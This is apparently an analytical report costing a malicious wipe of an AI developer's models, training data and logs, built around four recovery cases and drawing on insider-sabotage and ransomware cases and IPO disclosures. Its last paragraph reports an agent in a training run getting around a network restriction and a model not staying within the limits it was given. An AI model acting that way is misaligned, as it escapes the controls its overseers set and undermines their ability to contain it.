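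The award covers the staff time, computing and similar costs of repairing the data, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). It excludes the value of stalled projects and of anything the company never recovered. At $2.50 an hour, the whole $30,000 would have bought 12,000 H100-hours, or one day on 500 chips. That is very little for rebuilding several models and years of material, so the company may have recovered most of the files from elsewhere or claimed only the expenses it could document.

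The Beijing award comes to about $340 per terabyte. At that rate, the 2 TB of weights from a $1.2 billion training run would be worth less than $700, and OpenAI's 1,500 PB of tables and logs would be worth $510 million. Scaling the award by data size therefore gives the wrong answer for both.

The case is more useful as evidence about detection. The deletion ran at about 5 TB an hour, so an alarm in the first hour would have saved more than 80 TB. Closing the department's accounts on the old cluster when its right to use the cluster ended would have saved all 89 TB. Storing a copy at Amazon's archive price would have cost $88 a month.

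### What Sysdig's estimate counts

Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the security software vendor Sysdig, put the cost of rebuilding one model that a business has fine-tuned for its own needs at about $75,000 to $500,000 (*JADEPUFFER evolves*, 2026). His range covers cloud GPU time over several training runs and the hours of the engineers who manage them. He considers the hardware cost of a single run relatively modest. Most of the expense comes from the number of runs a team needs to get a usable model, and from the people who design and check them.

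The estimate is per model, so a company that keeps several variants on the same storage could lose all of them at once. It excludes lost business and the cost of reconstructing the training data, which would have to be done before retraining if the data disappeared with the model. Clark gives no chip-hours, number of runs or wages, so the range is hard to check or adapt to another company. Elsewhere in the article he writes that training one model can cost "upwards of $500,000", which puts the top of his range closer to the middle of the possible costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* repeats the range but attributes it to Sysdig, so it is not a second estimate.

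A business in Clark's example can go back to the base model it started with, because someone else made that model and still has it. A frontier developer's base model is its own most expensive file. Repeating a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost 2,400 times the highest figure in Clark's range.

The range does apply to a frontier developer's customers, who may have had their own versions of its models fine-tuned. If a wipe destroyed a thousand such versions and each cost $75,000 to $500,000, as Clark suggests, the bill would be $75 million to $500 million. It would be much smaller if the customers had kept their data and settings, since most of the engineering would already be done.

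### What a prospectus discloses

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks to investors, so its prospectus might discuss the loss of its models. The best candidate is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which devotes about 94 of its 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes its warnings that hackers could gain access to information about the company's finances and models, its other intellectual property, and users' personal data. The attackers might work for a state or get a job at Anthropic under a false identity, and outsiders might pressure staff to hand over information.

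These warnings concern theft and disclosure, which RAND also studied. An insider with the same access could delete files, but the passages CBS News describes do not estimate the cost of deletion. The prospectus also warns that the company's "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That warning concerns harm from models that behave in unintended ways, and it does not indicate whether insurance would pay to retrain a deleted model.

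The prospectus is more useful for its accounts, which supply the spending and revenue for a worked estimate.

### The company in the worked estimate

The four cases below estimate what a successful wipe would cost, not how likely one is. The most expensive case is also the hardest to bring about, because the attacker would have to reach the storage of the developer, its cloud partners and its data contractors.

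The example company spends $11.9 billion a year on computing for training, research and internal use of its models. That is twice the minimum that Tom's Hardware calculated for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and enough to rent about 540,000 H100s around the clock at $2.50 an hour each. The company spends a tenth of this, $1.2 billion, on one final training run of 468 million H100-hours, which matches the estimate for Grok 4 at 30% utilization. The run uses 250,000 chips for 78 days and costs $15 million a day.

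The company also owns a million preference comparisons and 1.2 million expert-written tasks. The number of tasks is what $1 billion buys at $830 each. The company's models already solve a third of the tasks, so it would replace only the other 800,000. Contractors could return half of those if their copies survive. Losing the experiment records would cost $0.9 billion, twice the earlier estimate for six months of Anthropic's records. The company would spend another $20 million on scanned books and less than $1 million on the computing needed to rebuild its text.

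The time estimates are less certain. The estimate assumes that investigating a wipe takes one week for a single run or model and four weeks for the whole company. Full recovery from the South Korean fire took 95 days, so four weeks may be optimistic. Testing a retrained model takes two more weeks.

| Case | Computing to repeat | Other purchases | Weeks to recover | Work that cannot be redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
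| A. A live run and its checkpoints | 234 million H100-hours ($0.6 billion) | None | 7 | Almost none |
| B. Every copy of one unreleased model | 468 million H100-hours ($1.2 billion) | None | 14 | The exact model, and the test results that applied to it |
| C. All weights, data and logs in the company's own storage; partners' copies, code and staff survive | 830 million H100-hours ($2.1 billion) | $0.4 billion | 17 | Reinforcement-learning samples, results of failed experiments, user feedback, web pages since taken down |
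| D. Every copy everywhere; code and staff survive | 830 million H100-hours ($2.1 billion) | $0.7 billion | 22 | The same as C, plus every released model and the customers' fine-tuned versions |

**Case A** is the average loss from a wipe that happens at a random moment during the run and stops it, when there is no offline copy. A wipe on the last day of the run would cost $1.2 billion and set the company back 12 weeks. With daily offline copies, a wipe would cost at most $15 million and set it back little more than a week.

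**Case B** is more expensive because the run had finished. The model is unreleased, so no partner has a copy on its serving machines. Because the data and logs survive, the company can start the repeat as soon as it trusts its systems. If the pretrained weights also survived, it would repeat only post-training, but that could still take more than half of the chip time. A company whose next model was nearly ready might not repeat the run at all.

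**Case C** is the first in which the company has to rebuild several things at once. It gets its released models back from its partners, if the contracts allow, and keeps selling them. It can rebuild the text during the four weeks of investigation if it has clean machines. Experts then need about eight weeks to write 400,000 replacement tasks, assuming they include everyone currently working for Mercor. Both jobs finish before the repeated run does, so the schedule is four weeks of investigation, eleven of training and two of testing. Rerunning the lost experiments takes seven weeks on the chips that the repeated run isn't using, which leaves no computing for new research during that time.

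**Case D** costs only $0.3 billion more to rebuild than case C, because one new flagship would replace every model the company had released. The extra money pays mostly to rewrite the tasks that contractors can no longer return. Experts need 16 weeks to write all 800,000 tasks, so their work, rather than the chips, now determines how long the rebuild takes. Case D is much worse than case C because the company has nothing to sell.

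The table leaves out salaries, legal costs, new data licences and the cost of measuring how hard each replacement task is. At Mechanize's estimate of $480 a task, measuring difficulty would cost $0.2 billion in case C and $0.4 billion in case D, although the true cost would probably be lower.

### Which assumptions move the totals

Case C totals $2.5 billion. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

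| Assumption | Range | Total for case C |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments to repeat, as a share of research spending outside final runs | 4% to 24% | $2.0–4.2 billion |
| Cost of the final run, for different utilization and amounts of reinforcement learning | $0.6–2.3 billion | $1.9–3.6 billion |
| Price of an H100-hour in the final run | $1.50 to $3.90 | $2.0–3.1 billion |
| Human data to replace | $50 million to $1 billion | $2.2–3.1 billion |
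| Computing to rebuild the text | $0.7–7 million | $2.5 billion |

The estimate depends most on the share of experiments that would have to be repeated. That share also has the weakest evidence, because it comes from the earlier guesses about retrying failed ideas. Those guesses assume that the staff are still there. If the staff and the code were gone too, the company might have to repeat much of the $10.7 billion a year that it spends outside final runs. The cost of the final run is better established, but estimates for the same model still differ by a factor of two.

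Case C would cost $1.1 billion if the experiments, the final run and the human data were all at the low end, and $5.9 billion if all three were at the high end. Rebuilding the text wouldn't visibly change either total, even at ten times the estimated cost, although the company can't start training without it.

The number of chips changes how long recovery takes but has little effect on its cost. On 500,000 chips, the repeated run would take 39 days instead of 78, and Case C would take about 14 weeks because the company would have to wait for the experts to finish their tasks. On 100,000 chips, Case C would take 34 weeks.

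A bigger company would lose more. If OpenAI spent half of its planned $50 billion for computing in 2026 on research, its research budget would be about twice the example company's, and repeating its experiments and final runs would cost roughly twice as much.

### The price of delay

Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), which is about $0.9 billion a week. The company told prospective investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Insider as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), which is $1.3 billion a week. An estimate of lost sales therefore goes out of date within a few months.

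In cases A to C the company keeps selling its existing models and loses only what the new one would have added:

lost profit = weekly revenue × rise in sales from the new model × share of revenue kept × weeks of delay

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. If a new model raises sales by 10%, each week of delay costs about $85 million. The seven weeks of case A would cost $0.6 billion, the 14 weeks of case B $1.2 billion and the 17 weeks of case C $1.4 billion. If the new model raised sales by 20%, these figures would double. These losses overlap with the computing costs, so adding the two in full would count some losses twice.

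The 10% is a guess, and there is evidence for both a higher and a lower figure. Models that reach the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, stay there for a median of about seven weeks. A model delayed by 14 weeks could easily arrive after a rival had passed it, and then it might add very little to sales.

Falling behind competitors seems to cost money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company's third-quarter revenue growth of 45% disappointing, after growth of almost 150% the quarter before. He attributes the slowdown partly to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', citing users' dislike of several releases and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Other possible causes he gives include data retention problems and a seasonal dip. If better models would have lifted growth from 45% to 70%, the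 weak quarter cost Anthropic $2.9 billion in revenue, or 17% of that quarter's revenue. But Anthropic still had models to sell, and its revenue rose by $5.2 billion.

A shortage of chips limits the loss, because a company with more demand than computing capacity sells most of that capacity whether or not the new model is ready. Anthropic told investors that it is in this position, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a company also has a strong reason to take the chips for a repeated run from research rather than from serving customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, so taking the run's $1.2 billion of chip time from serving would give up about $8 billion in revenue.

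Idle chips are a separate cost. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* notes that Anthropic has to pay for contracts it can't cancel, even if it doesn't use the computing. The example company's research chips cost $230 million a week, so leaving them all idle during a four-week investigation would waste $0.9 billion. The biggest contracts are growing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $0.7 billion a week, for capacity from SpaceX's AI business once all of it arrives. Anthropic can end that deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, which is too slow to help during an emergency.

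### When there is nothing to sell

In case D the company has no model, so it loses sales of its existing products as well as the new one. Its quickest way to resume sales is to fine-tune another company's open-weight model. Suppose it sells nothing for the four weeks this takes, then earns half its normal revenue from the stopgap until the new flagship is ready in week 22. It would lose $16.8 billion of revenue, or $11 billion of profit at the 66% of revenue it normally keeps. If it also had to keep paying for the idle serving chips, the lost profit would be about $13.5 billion.

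Both figures are at least about four times the $2.8 billion it would cost to rebuild the files. Unlike the delay in the other cases, these lost sales do not overlap with the computing bill, so the company would bear both.

The half is another guess, and it depends on how customers react. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September. If all customers left for the full 22 weeks, the lost profit would be about $19 billion. Some might never return, because a business that has moved its software to a rival's model may see no reason to switch again.

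Anthropic could afford these sums. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK, about eight times the revenue lost in the example. A developer with less money might have to raise more just after showing investors that it couldn't protect its main product. If even one copy of a released model survived on a partner's machines, case D would be much closer to case C.

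### The training pauses of 2026

Two developers paused some of their training for safety reasons in 2026, which gives some evidence of how losing a few weeks affects a company. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and had held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It released new models on 1 and 22 September, and its revenue grew by 45% that quarter.

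Both companies still released models despite their pauses, which suggests that the delay in a mild version of case A would do limited damage. But the pauses were partial, and the companies still had all their files, so staff could run other experiments and prepare for the restart. A company can also release a model during a pause if training has already finished, so the lost weeks would affect a later release.

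OpenAI paused training again in late September, this time for most tool use by its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed that decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. The release might have slipped without any pause, so the shelved release can't be used to estimate what the lost weeks cost.
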